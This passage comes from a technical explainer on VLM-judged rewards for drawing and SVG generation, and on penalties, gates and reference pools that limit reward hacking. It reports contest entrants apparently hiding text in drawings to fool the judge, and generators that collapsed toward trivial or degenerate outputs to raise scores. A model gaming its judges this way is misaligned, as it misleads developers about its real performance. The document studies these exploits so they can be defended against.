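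A judge that always answers no has a TNR of 1 and a TPR of 0, so this score gives it 1.00. A judge that accepts every success and only 1% of failures is far more useful, but it also scores 1.00. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the loop rarely recovered once it reached an instruction that made the judge always answer no. They therefore ran the loop ten times for each task, with two different meta-critics, and kept the best instruction.

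They report the judge's error rates before and after rewording for four tasks:

| Task | False passes before | False passes after | Successes accepted before | Successes accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can and place it | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

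Rewording the prompt removed the false passes in the three tasks that had any, and the stick task still had none. But in two of the four tasks, the judge also missed more successes. With the square nut, it accepted only one success in 15, which is close to always answering no. For the can, the formula's weighting determined which instruction scored higher. The old one scored 0.749 and the new one 1.007, but if TNR and TPR had counted equally, the old one would have scored higher, by 1.739 to 1.688. Missing a third of the good pictures is acceptable for a developer choosing one from thousands, but not for a judge that marks artists' submissions.

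The zeros in the table make the reworded judge look better than it is, because they come from the same clips that Gumbsch and colleagues used to choose the instructions. The robots' performance after training is better evidence. Controllers trained with the reworded judge generally did better than those trained with the original, and their success rate on simulated tasks was up to 40% higher. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate was 20% higher after about 100 attempts, about the same as with a hand-written success check. The real-robot figures are averages of only three runs.

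Some habits of the discovered instructions are worth copying by hand. They describe objects by their appearance, define success by what is visible in the final frame, and list what to ignore. But one instruction calls a blue stick red, which apparently suited how the VLM interpreted the scene, and two alternative instructions for closing a box require the box to be off the table, although the task was only to put the cover on. The robots trained with alternative instructions did about as well, so the odd wording did little harm there, but it could do more with drawings. If every approved fox in a small sample faced left, the loop might make facing left a requirement. A person should read the final wording and test it on examples that the loop never used.

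The failures in these clips were also unfinished stretches of successful demonstrations, not exploits found by a search. The loop mostly taught the judge not to give credit too early. To use it against gaming, a developer would have to supply high-scoring bad outputs and a varied set of good ones, and have people label them all. Demo2Reward hasn't shown that this works for creative tasks, but trying it would take few resources. With 150 labelled outputs, 100 rounds and ten runs, the judge would make about 150,000 judgements before training starts, and training itself would need no extra calls.

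### When rewording is enough

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that warnings in the prompt made VLM judges less susceptible to manipulation but didn't remove the problem. Rewording is probably enough only if the exploits are few, the judge can see them, and the developer can describe them.

The developer can check whether a VLM judge can detect an exploit by asking about it directly. For example, the developer can show the judge 20 clocks with the time written on the face and 20 without, and ask whether each one has a written time. If the judge can't tell them apart, a longer prompt is unlikely to help. The judge may well fail this check for physical errors such as misplaced shadows, since the judges Khan and colleagues tested were worst at those. Some faults don't show up in any single output. A judge that is shown one cartoon at a time can't detect that the generator now draws everything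 as a cartoon.

An exploit can be described in words only if people mostly agree on which outputs show it. Two people would nearly always agree on whether a response praises itself, but they might often disagree about whether a paragraph is pretentious, and a judge told to reject pretentious prose could also reject a difficult but good poem. If two people apply the description to the same 20 outputs and disagree on five of them, it isn't ready to go in the judge's prompt.

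A developer can tell how many exploits there are only after a few rounds of searching with the new question. Rather than add a fourth condition, the developer should try splitting the question. If every round still turns up a new exploit after the split, the developer has to change something other than the prompt.

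## Adding penalty terms and gates

When rewording the prompt doesn't stop an exploit, a developer can leave the judge as it is and change how its score becomes a reward. This requires a detector, a program or model that checks whether an output shows the exploit or defect. It can be as simple as a file-size check or as complicated as a second VLM.

### Subtracting and multiplying

A developer can use the detector's result in two ways. The first is to subtract a penalty:

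$$R = s - \lambda d$$

There are two ways to lower a score when a detector fires. A penalty term subtracts from the score, $R = s - \lambda d$, where $s$ is the judge's score, $d$ is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the weight. A gate multiplies the score by a factor, $R = s \times g$, where $g$ is 1 normally and smaller when the detector fires.

The weight has to be large enough to reverse the judge's mistake. Suppose a trivial output scores 0.9 and an honest one 0.7, and the detector fires on 80% of the trivial outputs and 10% of the honest ones. For honest outputs to come out ahead on average,

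$$0.7 - 0.1\lambda > 0.9 - 0.8\lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda > \frac{0.2}{0.8 - 0.1} \approx 0.29$$

The table compares several rules for the same detector:

| When the detector fires | Average for trivial outputs | Average for honest outputs | An honest output wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Subtract 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
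| Multiply by 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Multiply by 0 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0 |

The harsher rules separate the averages better, but they also penalize honest outputs more heavily when the detector wrongly flags them. This happens to one honest output in ten, and those outputs probably have something in common. If they are all posters with lettering, a generator trained on this reward will learn to stop making posters.

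The averages also understate the risk for a developer who runs a search. One trivial output in five escapes the detector and keeps its full score of 0.9, whatever the penalty weight. If a search draws five trivial outputs, there is a 67% chance that at least one escapes and beats every honest output. The same problem develops more slowly in training, because each update favours whichever kind of trivial output the detector misses. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help in either case, so the developer needs a detector that misses fewer trivial outputs.

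An output with a high enough score can still rank well after a fixed deduction, while multiplying by a factor below 1 takes more from high scores than from low ones. But multiplying backfires when scores can be negative, because halving −0.2 raises it to −0.1. A gate that multiplies by zero can also stall GRPO early in training, because GRPO learns from score differences within a group, and if none of the drawings in a group render, they all score zero. A factor such as 0.25 penalizes them but preserves their ranking.

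### Kaggle's drawing contest

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran a contest in 2025 called "Drawing with LLMs". Entrants built systems that turned a short description into an SVG. *Natural Language to SVG Generation by Enforcing Constraints through Reinforcement Learning* (Ansah) lists the rules. A file could be at most 10,000 bytes, could use only elements and attributes from an approved list, and couldn't contain photographs or other pixel data. The system had five minutes per drawing.

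The scoring code enforces the rules on the files with the strictest possible gate: if one file breaks them, the whole submission fails. Each drawing that gets through receives two marks. For the first, $V$, the VLM PaliGemma 2 answers multiple-choice questions about the picture, such as whether there is a red circle. Its mark for each question is the probability it gives to the right answer, and $V$ is the average. The second mark, $A$, comes from an aesthetic predictor, a small network that takes CLIP's description of a picture as a vector and estimates how attractive people would find it. The code combines them with a third quantity, $n$, the number of characters PaliGemma 2 returns when asked to transcribe any text in the picture:

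$$\text{score} = \frac{1.25\,V A}{0.25\,V + A} \times \min\left(1,\ e^{\,4-n}\right)$$

The fraction is a weighted harmonic mean, with 80% of the weight on $V$. It acts partly as a gate because a very low mark for either $V$ or $A$ pulls the result down sharply. An attractive sunset submitted for every brief might have $V = 0.05$ and $A = 0.9$. An ordinary average with the same weights would give it 0.22, but the harmonic mean gives it 0.06.

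The last factor penalizes lettering. The first four characters carry no penalty, because the VLM can mistake stray marks for letters. Each character after that cuts the score by 63%. A drawing with $V = 0.8$ and $A = 0.6$ scores 0.75 without text, 0.28 with five characters, and 0.01 with eight.

The rule is harsh because written words can mislead VLM judges, but the detector only counts letters, whether or not the brief called for them. A drawing of a bakery with "BAKERY" over the door would keep 14% of its score, while a café with "CAFE" would keep all of it. This probably did little harm in the contest if most descriptions were like the two Ansah illustrates, which ask for purple pyramids around a bronze cone and magenta trapezoids on a silver sheet. It would be a bad rule for a general drawing tool. A blank canvas that got $V = 0.25$ from lucky guesses and $A = 0.4$ would score 0.27, about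 the same as the good drawing with five characters in it.

### The filters in front of the judge

Before PaliGemma 2 answers any questions, the code renders the drawing at 384 by 384 pixels and puts it through six steps:

1. Crop up to 3% from each edge at random, then stretch the picture back to full size.
2. Compress it as a JPEG.
3. Apply a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 9-by-9 block around it.
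4. Remove the finest detail with a low-pass filter.
5. Smooth the colours while keeping the edges.
6. Compress it again.

The aim is presumably to destroy patterns that could mislead a model but are too fine for a person to notice. The aesthetic predictor scores the filtered picture as well.

For the text check, the code makes a separate copy of the original rendering, crops up to 5% from each edge and compresses the result once, without the blurring. This difference is sensible because small lettering should vanish from the copy the judge answers questions about but stay legible in the text check's copy, so adding it brings a penalty and no benefit.

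The filters can also erase legitimate detail. A median filter of that size erases a straight line up to four pixels wide, because the line never fills half of any block. A fox drawn in fine pen strokes would reach the judge as an almost empty page. A developer who copies these filters should look at some filtered pictures before trusting the scores.

### How leading entrants still gained

In *SVG Diffusion*, clarkkev writes that their own fourth-placed entry was the only one in the top five that didn't "attack" the contest's metrics. By clarkkev's account, the first- and second-placed entrants had worked out how to hide text in their drawings, and the third- and fifth-placed entrants had found ways to optimise directly for the aesthetic score. This account comes from a rival and doesn't explain the methods, but it is specific enough to take seriously and fits the weaknesses of the scoring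 code.

The text penalty depends on what PaliGemma 2 transcribes, but lettering missing from the transcript can still affect the model's answers, because it transcribes and answers in separate calls with different instructions and differently processed copies of the picture. The penalty therefore left an incentive to write the answer on the picture where the text check would miss it. Using one model as both judge and detector may have made this easier, though a second model would have missed some text too.

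Apart from the filters, nothing in the code penalises a picture for being optimised against the aesthetic predictor. The harmonic mean limits the gain from doing so. With $V$ at 0.8, raising $A$ from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts the score from 0.75 to 0.80, while keeping $A$ at 0.6 and raising $V$ to 0.95 lifts it to 0.85. A gain of 0.05 could still matter in a close contest. The code also sets no upper limit on $A$, which is the predictor's output divided by 10, so a picture that pushed the predictor above 10 would keep gaining.

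The fourth-place entry is hard to separate sharply from these entries because it also optimised a score. It used an image generator fine-tuned with DRaFT, a method that follows the gradient of a reward, then converted the generator's pictures into rough SVGs and refined them. The fair test is whether the drawings got better as a result, and someone has to look at them to tell, because hidden text and better drawing both raise the final score.

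### A reward that an empty file almost satisfies

Ansah's own system for the contest shows how easily checks can crowd out the thing they are meant to protect. It trained a language model with GRPO on five rewards:

| Check | Reward |
|---|---|
| Four formatting tags are present | 0.25 each |
| The tags are in the right order | 0.5 |
| The file is within 10,000 bytes | 0.5, or −1.0 if it is too long |
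| The code opens and closes as an SVG | 1.0 |
| The picture matches the description, according to an image-text model | 0 to 1 |

If the rewards are added together, a valid file with no shapes in it earns 3.0 out of a possible 4.0 before its match with the description is scored. A perfect drawing that is one byte too long earns 2.5, less than the empty file. That is right for this contest, where an overlong file is worthless, and it shows that a large enough penalty can work as a gate. The other checks are more worrying because, while the model still makes formatting mistakes, it can gain more by fixing them than by drawing better, and short, simple files are the easiest to get right. Once every output in a group passes the checks, the 3.0 points cancel out and only the match with the description matters.

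Ansah reports that nearly all the trained model's files met the constraints in internal tests. Ansah also mentions occasional reward hacking, in which the model at first raised its reward in degenerate ways without drawing better, but doesn't describe them. Multiplying these terms would be safer. If the match score were multiplied by 1 for a valid file and 0 for an invalid one, an empty file would earn only the image-text model's score for a blank picture.

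### A detector for malformed pictures

Text is fairly easy to detect, but extra limbs and melted objects are harder. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to build a detector for them. The researchers first trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several existing rewards, for about 3,000 steps each. One was the preference model HPS, another was an object detector that checked whether the requested things were present, and a third was a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. They also tried HPS and the object detector together.

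Each reward affected the images differently. Training with HPS produced vivid, over-saturated pictures, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The object detector and the fine-tuned VLM led to plain scenes with one object in the middle. All of the rewards also produced malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head.

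To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair had one picture that people had labelled clean and one they had labelled malformed, both for the same prompt. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the clean picture higher, with a tie worth half a point.

| Reward model | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Malformed picture scored higher | Accuracy |
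|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward, another preference model | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward, the new detector | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS was barely better than chance at scoring the well-formed picture above the malformed one. The aesthetic predictor, the same type as the one in the Kaggle contest, scored the malformed picture higher more often than not. The object detector and the fine-tuned VLM mostly gave ties, which is understandable, since a chair with five legs still counts as a chair. In GRPO, a tie doesn't push the model towards malformed pictures or away from them.

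ArtifactReward is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen VLM that answers yes or no to whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. As with the clock question, the score comes from the probabilities of the two answers. If $p$ is the share that goes to "yes", the reward is $1-p$. Adding $\lambda(1-p)$ to a reward is the same as subtracting $\lambda p$, except for a constant that GRPO cancels out, so ArtifactReward acts as a penalty that grows with the probability of "yes".

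The question began as "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" An automatic procedure much like Demo2Reward then reworded it, using about 200 labelled pictures and keeping the best versions from each round. The score for each picture was

$$y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a malformed picture and 0 for a clean one. This score penalises confident mistakes in both directions. Suppose half the pictures are malformed. A question that always led to 1% for "yes" would average about −2.3, while one that always led to 50% would average −0.7. The procedure is therefore much less likely to settle on a detector that always gives the same answer, which was the trap in Gumbsch and colleagues' robot experiments.

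The final question tells the VLM to look for odd lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles and intentional surrealism. Without that last instruction, the detector might flag Cubist portraits as flawed. Nobody appears to have tested how well the VLM follows it, and the 202 pairs don't measure this. The paper also doesn't say whether those pairs were separate from the pictures used to write the question. If they overlap, the 80% figure is too high.

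### Results with and without the detector

The researchers repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added, and also tried it with T2I-R1, an earlier set-up that already combined four rewards. GPT-4o then marked the pictures on a benchmark called WISE. These are the results for the smaller Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetics without it | Aesthetics with it |
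|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Realism rose every time. The marks for matching the prompt rose too, but only by 0.004 to 0.025. Aesthetic marks fell in the three set-ups that included HPS, probably because the pictures lost some of their exaggerated colour, which made them worse only if people liked that colour.

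The evidence for the penalty is strongest with the larger, 7-billion-parameter generator. Training it with HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, while training it with both HPS and ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.66. On a second benchmark the gains were much smaller, and one combination got slightly worse.

AI judges gave all these scores, and the study doesn't report what people thought of the trained generators' pictures. Human ratings would make the results more convincing, because the judges Khan and colleagues tested were worst at spotting errors of this kind. But GPT-4o comes from a different model family than the detector, so the gains are unlikely to come only from the detector's biases.

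The detector would be dangerous by itself, because a blank canvas has no malformed objects and should get nearly full marks. Even with the other rewards, the generator may gain by drawing fewer and simpler things. The terms also differ in scale. In one pair of pictures showing shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave 0.329 to the clean picture and 0.336 to the malformed one, while ArtifactReward gave 0.75 and 0.27. The second gap is about 70 times the first, so adding the raw scores would make the reward depend almost entirely on ArtifactReward. It is better to divide each term by its typical spread before choosing weights.

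### Relying less on the judge

A developer can also shrink the judge's share of the reward and fill the rest with things that a program can measure. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeGame*, do this for a system of language models that write small browser games and revise them over several versions. They give three reasons for not relying on a model's creativity score:

- Scores bunch together. GPT-type models tend to give 7 out of 10 whatever the game.
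- A rise from 7 to 8 can't be told apart from noise.
- Optimising the score risks producing games that sound creative in a description but play like existing ones.

Their reward has five positive terms and two penalties:

$$R = 0.20M + 0.25S + 0.20N + 0.15L + 0.10P - 0.15C - 0.10G$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $M$ | Whether the game contains the mechanics that the system planned |
| $S$ | How much the mechanics changed from the previous version |
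| $N$ | How new the mechanics are compared with an archive of 774 |
| $L$ | A language model's creativity score, rescaled so that 3 out of 10 gives 0 and 10 gives 1 |
| $P$ | How well the code does in a technical test |
| $C$ | Penalty for changes that are only cosmetic |
| $G$ | Penalty for losing basics such as the game loop or the controls |

A mechanic here is a rule of play, such as the bird in Flappy Bird rising when the player presses a button. The system then applies two gates. It multiplies the reward by 0.25 if a playability score is below 0.6, and by 0.5 if the game fails the technical test. Ma and colleagues call the first gate soft and the second hard, although the first reduces the reward more.

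Two invented examples show how the formula works. In the first, a working game has new colours and music but the same rules, and the language model gives it 9 out of 10. With $M = 0.4$, $N = 0.1$, $P = 1$, no structural change and the full cosmetic penalty, its total is 0.18. A 7 from the model would lower that by only 0.04, so flattering the judge gains little. In the second, an original game with $M = 0.8$, $S = 0.6$, $N = 0.5$, $P = 0.4$ and a 7 from the model gets 0.54. If it fails the technical test, it gets 0.27, which is still more than the working game. Ma and colleagues describe the gate as critical for not rewarding games that don't run, but halving the reward isn't enough to guarantee that. The gates can even help a very bad game. If penalties bring its total down to −0.2, failing the test raises it to −0.1. Setting negative totals to zero before applying the gates would avoid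 this.

Ma and colleagues also argue that nobody can game the technical test by pleasing a language model, because the test runs the code, but only an optional part of it does. The part that always runs inspects the code without executing it, checking for things such as balanced brackets and a game loop that starts. The optional part opens the game in a browser and sends it some key presses, but it requires only that the game paints the screen and the browser reports no errors, so a game that shows nothing but a plain green rectangle could pass.

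The remaining terms are harder to fake than a creativity score, but they depend on a list of the mechanics in each game. If a language model draws up that list, the list could be manipulated, for example with code comments that describe mechanics the game doesn't have. Rewarding structural change could also favor new rules that make the game worse.

The evidence for the formula is thin. Ma and colleagues describe four series of games in some detail. In one, the system started from Flappy Bird and arrived at a game in which a clean pass through a gate changes the gates ahead, which sounds like a change in the rules and not just the graphics. But they chose the examples, and they report no comparison with games made under an ordinary creativity score. They state that the model's scores, which average about 7 out of 10 for creativity, haven't been checked against human judgement, and they report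 no test of the combined reward against players' opinions. The system is also a weak test of the formula, because it has saved only 88 games and uses the reward to decide which past lessons to reuse, not to train a model. A training run with hundreds of thousands of games would be a much harder test.

### The cost of scoring only faults

A judge can itself be built from penalties, starting at full marks and deducting points for each fault. This is attractive because faults are easier to define than merits. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with one that scores merits and found that the penalty-based judge could make the results less varied. The experiment covered only text.

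Researchers trained a small language model to write "primers", short pieces of advice on how to approach a prompt. A primer for a story about a girl and her dog might suggest giving the dog an unusual skill. A second model, which they left unchanged, wrote responses with the primer in view. The reward for a primer was the product of several scores, including the quality of the responses, how much they differed from one another, and an AI judge's rating of the primer. A primer therefore had to do reasonably well on every score to earn a high reward.

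They tried two versions of the judge:

- The merit judge marked each primer from 0 to 100 on five criteria, such as how specific it was and whether it offered a way of thinking about the prompt. The score was the average, with a gate that set it to zero if the primer talked about the model instead of addressing it.
- The penalty judge started at 100. It took off 10 points for each of three serious faults, such as piling up unrelated strategies, and 3 points for each of four minor ones, such as advice so general that it would suit any prompt.

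Each trained model helped produce 64 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts. A classifier grouped responses with roughly the same meaning into clusters, so more clusters meant more distinct ideas. The stricter count, in the last column, included only responses that were clearly different from what the response model would have written without a primer and at least as good as its average without one. Some training runs added a reward for deviation, which is distance from the model's usual responses without a primer.

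| Judge | Reward for deviation | Quality out of 100 | Distinct clusters | Distinct clusters of good, unusual responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | No | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| Penalty | No | 88.9 | 34.1 | 10.4 |
| Merit | Yes | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |
| Penalty | Yes | 83.6 | 48.4 | 21.5 |

Without the reward for deviation, the penalty judge cut the stricter count by about a third, from 16.1 to 10.4, but quality barely changed, so a developer who watched only the quality score would have missed the loss. Albalak and colleagues explain that the penalty judge discourages faults but never rewards substance, so the model settled on clean, safe primers that did little to vary the responses. With the reward for deviation, the differences between the two judges were within the margins of error.

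The explanation is plausible, but the two judges also differ in range. A primer with all seven faults loses only 42 of 100 points, whereas the merit judge can score a primer at zero. Since the reward is a product, the penalty judge could never cut it by more than 42%, except when the code couldn't read a reply. Part of the loss may therefore come from the judge's limited effect on the reward rather than its focus on faults. Heavier deductions would help separate the two explanations. The margins of error cover differences between prompts but not chance differences between training runs.

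The same experiments include a useful gate design. When the reward for deviation was on, the quality score $q$ from a preference model went through a smooth curve, $1/(1+e^{-(q+5)})$, before it entered the product. A response with $q = -7$ kept 12% of its reward, one at −5 kept half, one at −3 kept 88%, and one at 0 kept 99%. Raising the score above 0 added almost nothing, so the model being trained had little to gain from responses that the preference model greatly overrated. Unlike a strict cut-off, the curve also gives some reward for improving a poor response.

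Such a gate may set the bar for "good enough" too low. Albalak and colleagues used the same curve to train a model that answered prompts directly, with rewards for diversity and deviation. Its average answer shrank from 261 tokens (words or parts of words) to 23, and its quality score from a separate judge fell from 90.5 to 77.3. When asked to imagine arriving in a new era as a time traveller, it replied with a single line about neon. The rewards for diversity and deviation may have caused the shrinking, but the gate didn't prevent it. Before training, a developer can check the bar by reading some outputs that only just clear it, because the generator may produce many like them.

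## Comparing each work with hand-picked examples

Some exploits survive both a new prompt and a penalty. A developer can then have the judge compare each work with a reference pool, which is a set of hand-picked examples, instead of marking it. The judge says whether the work beats each example, and the score is the share of comparisons it wins. A drawing that beats three of four examples scores 0.75.

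Comparing each work with hand-picked examples suits vision-language models (VLMs), which tend to rank works better than they score them. It should also make it harder to game the judge with trivial outputs, because a blank canvas gains nothing unless the judge ranks it above a picture that somebody liked.

### Nine rewards and a clip-art flower

In *Training AI to Paint with Code*, Narreddi (2026) describes training a language model to paint a peach hibiscus in watercolour. The model writes JavaScript for p5.brush, a library in which colour bleeds past the edge of a shape, much as wet paint does.

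The first reward had nine parts. Three were based on the program, with 5% for compiling, 5% for using p5.brush and 32% for length. Another 10% came from HPSv3, a version of the Human Preference Score. AI judges determined the other 48% by giving separate marks for following the prompt, recognisability, aesthetics, technique and depth. The reward rose to about 0.65 and stayed there, and every painting was a flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals.

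The judges' marks, on a scale of 0 to 10, were mostly near zero, and the five marks correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, so they were close to a single mark counted five times. The length reward reached its maximum by step 30 and stopped distinguishing between paintings. A program that passed all three checks received 0.42 whatever it painted, so about 0.23 of the total reward of 0.65 came from the picture, out of a possible 0.58.

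Narreddi then sorted 1,664 generated paintings by hand into "love", "okay" and "nope", and used the 117 marked "love" to start a reference pool. A judge compared each new painting with two from the pool. This pairwise score replaced the five marks and made up 60% of the reward. HPSv3 made up 30%, and checks on the code and its length made up 5% each. Narreddi reports that the next run reached the old plateau three times faster and kept climbing.

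The speed is weak evidence, because 0.65 on the new reward isn't equivalent to 0.65 on the old one. When introducing the pool, Narreddi also cut the weight on length, tripled HPSv3's weight and removed the duplicate marks. Any of these other changes could have improved the paintings.

### Three runs with one pool

Hugging Face reproduced the method in September 2026 and published the code, the pool of reference paintings and every painting. One person there ran the project, chose the references and assessed the results. Four language models wrote painting programs from photographs of hibiscus flowers and revised them over three rounds, using criticism from a vision-language model. The person running the project then rated the resulting paintings one at a time and kept 178 for the pool, none by a human painter, divided into "love" and "okay".

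The judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, compares each new painting with four references, two from each tier, in both orders. Its prompt describes what to value, such as translucent washes and soft edges. The reward is

$$R = 0.05g + 0.05l + 0.60w + 0.30h$$

where $g$ is a gate, $l$ mildly favours longer code, $w$ is the share of comparisons won and $h$ is the HPSv3 score. The gate checks that the program runs, uses the library, puts real pigment on the canvas and doesn't try tricks such as writing text. With eight comparisons per painting, each win is worth 0.075. Narreddi had compared paintings only with the top tier. The Hugging Face author added the "okay" tier so that a weak model would sometimes win early in training.

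Two other runs used different weights. The arrows in the table run from the average over the first third of training to the average over the final third, except in the last row, which counts paintings.

| | Judge-led | Preference-led | Preference-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on pairwise judge | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Weight on HPSv3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Training steps | 110 | 110 | 60 |
| Reward | 0.45 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.71 |
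| Share of comparisons won | 0.36 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.83 | not used |
| HPSv3 score | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.82 | 0.57 → 0.71 |
| Paint coverage | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.30 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Paintings with a reward under 0.3 | 99 → 16 | 37 → 4 | 33 → 11 |

According to the notes published with the preference-led model, HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-led*, total rewards aren't comparable between runs because each run mixes the parts differently. The individual parts are easier to compare. The preference-led run gave the pairwise judge half as much weight as the judge-led run did, but its paintings won more comparisons. The pairwise score is the noisiest part of the reward, so giving more weight to the steadier HPSv3 may have helped the model learn. The result may also have been luck, since there was only one run of each mix.

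The judge-led paintings did worse against the pool, but the author, who had chosen the pool, liked them best and called them the most diverse and the most artistically interesting. This is one person's impression, and the author knew which run each painting came from, but it is a reason not to treat the win rate as a measure of the author's taste.

### Whose taste the comparison measures

Hugging Face's post makes a stronger claim, that the pool is the judge's only standard and the score is therefore the author's taste. This seems too strong, because the VLM still picks the winner, and a win over an "okay" painting counts as much as a win over a loved one. Suppose the VLM has a consistent liking $u(x)$ for each painting $x$. Its score against references $r_1$ to $r_m$ is then

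$$w(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[u(x) > u(r_j)]$$

which is the share of references that the VLM likes less than $x$. If the VLM's likings for four references are 5, 6, 7 and 8, a painting at 6.5 scores 0.5 and a painting at 9 scores 1. An exploit that the VLM likes at 12 also scores 1. Changing the pool changes the scores, but it can't put a painting that the VLM likes less above one that it likes more.

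Real VLMs aren't that consistent, so the author's taste could still have some influence. A loose, wet reference beside the new painting might make the VLM give more weight to looseness. The written description also carries some of the author's taste. Nobody has measured how much either contributes. An easy test would be to have the judge compare loved references with okay ones, but Hugging Face reports no such test. If the loved ones win only about half the time, the judge doesn't share the taste that went into the ratings. Narreddi plans to train a small reward model on the ratings themselves, which would address this more directly.

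A painting that beat every okay reference and no loved one would score 0.5. The preference-led paintings finished with an average of 0.83, so they must have beaten loved references at least 66% of the time. The rising win rate could mean that the model learned to paint better than the author's favourites, but it could just as well mean that the model learned the VLM's taste. The author could find out by rating a mix of new paintings and old favourites without knowing which is which.

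### Why blank canvases lost

Near-blank canvases and shapeless washes scored under 0.3 in all three runs, and the model learned to avoid them first. In the judge-led run, the share of paintings scoring under 0.3 fell from about a third to about one in 20. Some of these low-scoring paintings were probably passable flowers, since a painting that loses all eight comparisons in that run can score at most 0.40, and scores 0.28 if its HPSv3 score is 0.6.

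HPSv3 and the gate seem to have been enough to discourage bad paintings without the reference pool. Bad paintings also scored low and became rarer in the preference-only run, which had no pairwise judge. HPSv3 scores a picture against a description, and an empty page is a poor match for a description of a hibiscus. The gate also rejects canvases without real pigment.

According to the notes to HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-only*, the model learned to avoid bad paintings, not to make better ones. The median reward rose by 0.155 over the run, while the best painting of each step improved by only 0.034. The pairwise judge may have helped more with the good paintings. Improvements among them added 0.12 to the average reward in the judge-led run and 0.16 in the preference-led run, but only 0.03 in the preference-only run. The preference-only run was also shorter and used a different mix of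 rewards, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

Two other features of the project made gaming less likely. The prompt limits the model to ten of p5.brush's 47 functions. Together these paint filled shapes, so lettering would be awkward even without the gate. The runs were also so small that a rare exploit had little chance to appear, since 110 steps at eight paintings per step produce only 880 paintings.

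Hugging Face reports no run that used the pairwise judge alone, left out the gate, or had the same VLM score each work instead of comparing it with others. Any of these would help show which part produced the result. Testing blank canvases directly would take much less compute. Comparing fifty of them with four references each, in both orders, would take 400 calls to the judge and no training.

### What went wrong in the watercolour runs

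**The paintings became more alike during each run**, and by the end the typical ones looked like versions of one flower. The author blames the pool, which was built from a single subject, and expects a more diverse pool to give more diverse paintings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the preference-only run didn't use the pool, yet the author thought it converged the most, with most of its paintings ending up with the same colours. Every prompt in all three runs also asked for a peach hibiscus, so a developer who wants variety should probably vary the prompts as well as the pool.

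**Failed renders counted as bad paintings.** When the renderer timed out or a scorer didn't respond, the painting got a reward of zero. This affected about 1.5% of paintings overall and 5.2% in the worst run. With eight paintings in a group, about 11% of groups would contain at least one false zero at the overall rate, and about 35% at the worst run's rate. The time limit may also have accidentally penalized rich paintings, because bleeds and textures are slow to compute and renders took 69 to 96 seconds against a limit of 90. The author changed the code to leave failed renders out of the group.

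A single zero can also make the differences between good paintings count for much less. Suppose seven paintings score from 0.60 to 0.72 in steps of 0.02 and an eighth scores 0.66. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, so the advantages of the best and worst of the seven differ by about 3.2. If the eighth painting scores zero instead, the larger spread reduces that difference to about 0.5. Genuine gate rejections caused the same problem, so the author turned the division off.

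**Some references were harder to beat than others.** The judge drew a new set of four references at each step. In the judge-led run, the reward fell by half a point between steps 11 and 12, although the paintings looked about equally good. The reward fell mostly because the references drawn at step 12 were the hardest of the run. If the pairwise score accounted for the whole drop, the share of comparisons won fell by more than 80 percentage points.

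GRPO is mostly protected from this, because all eight paintings in a group are compared with the same references. However, if every painting loses every comparison, the model learns nothing from the pairwise score. The reward curve is not protected, so to track progress, a developer should compare paintings from different steps with one fixed set of references and keep that set out of training.

A flat curve can also be misleading. Before these runs, the author had changed the pool, removed noise from the renderer and switched off the pairwise judge, but the model still didn't learn. The problem was the training settings, including a learning rate that was too low. It would have been better to start with an easier control task with no AI judge, which the author tried later.

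All of this comes from one project on one subject, and Hugging Face warns that the trained model doesn't generalise to other drawing tasks.

### Abstract drawings that compete with each other

A developer who has no reference pool can have a generator's outputs compete with one another. Krol and McCormack tried this in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model* (International Conference on Computational Creativity, 2026), using a professional artist's drawing software. The software traces looping abstract lines controlled by 17 numbers, and the artist has exhibited and sold works made with it. A genetic algorithm creates each new generation of drawings by blending the numbers of highly ranked drawings and randomly changing some of those numbers.

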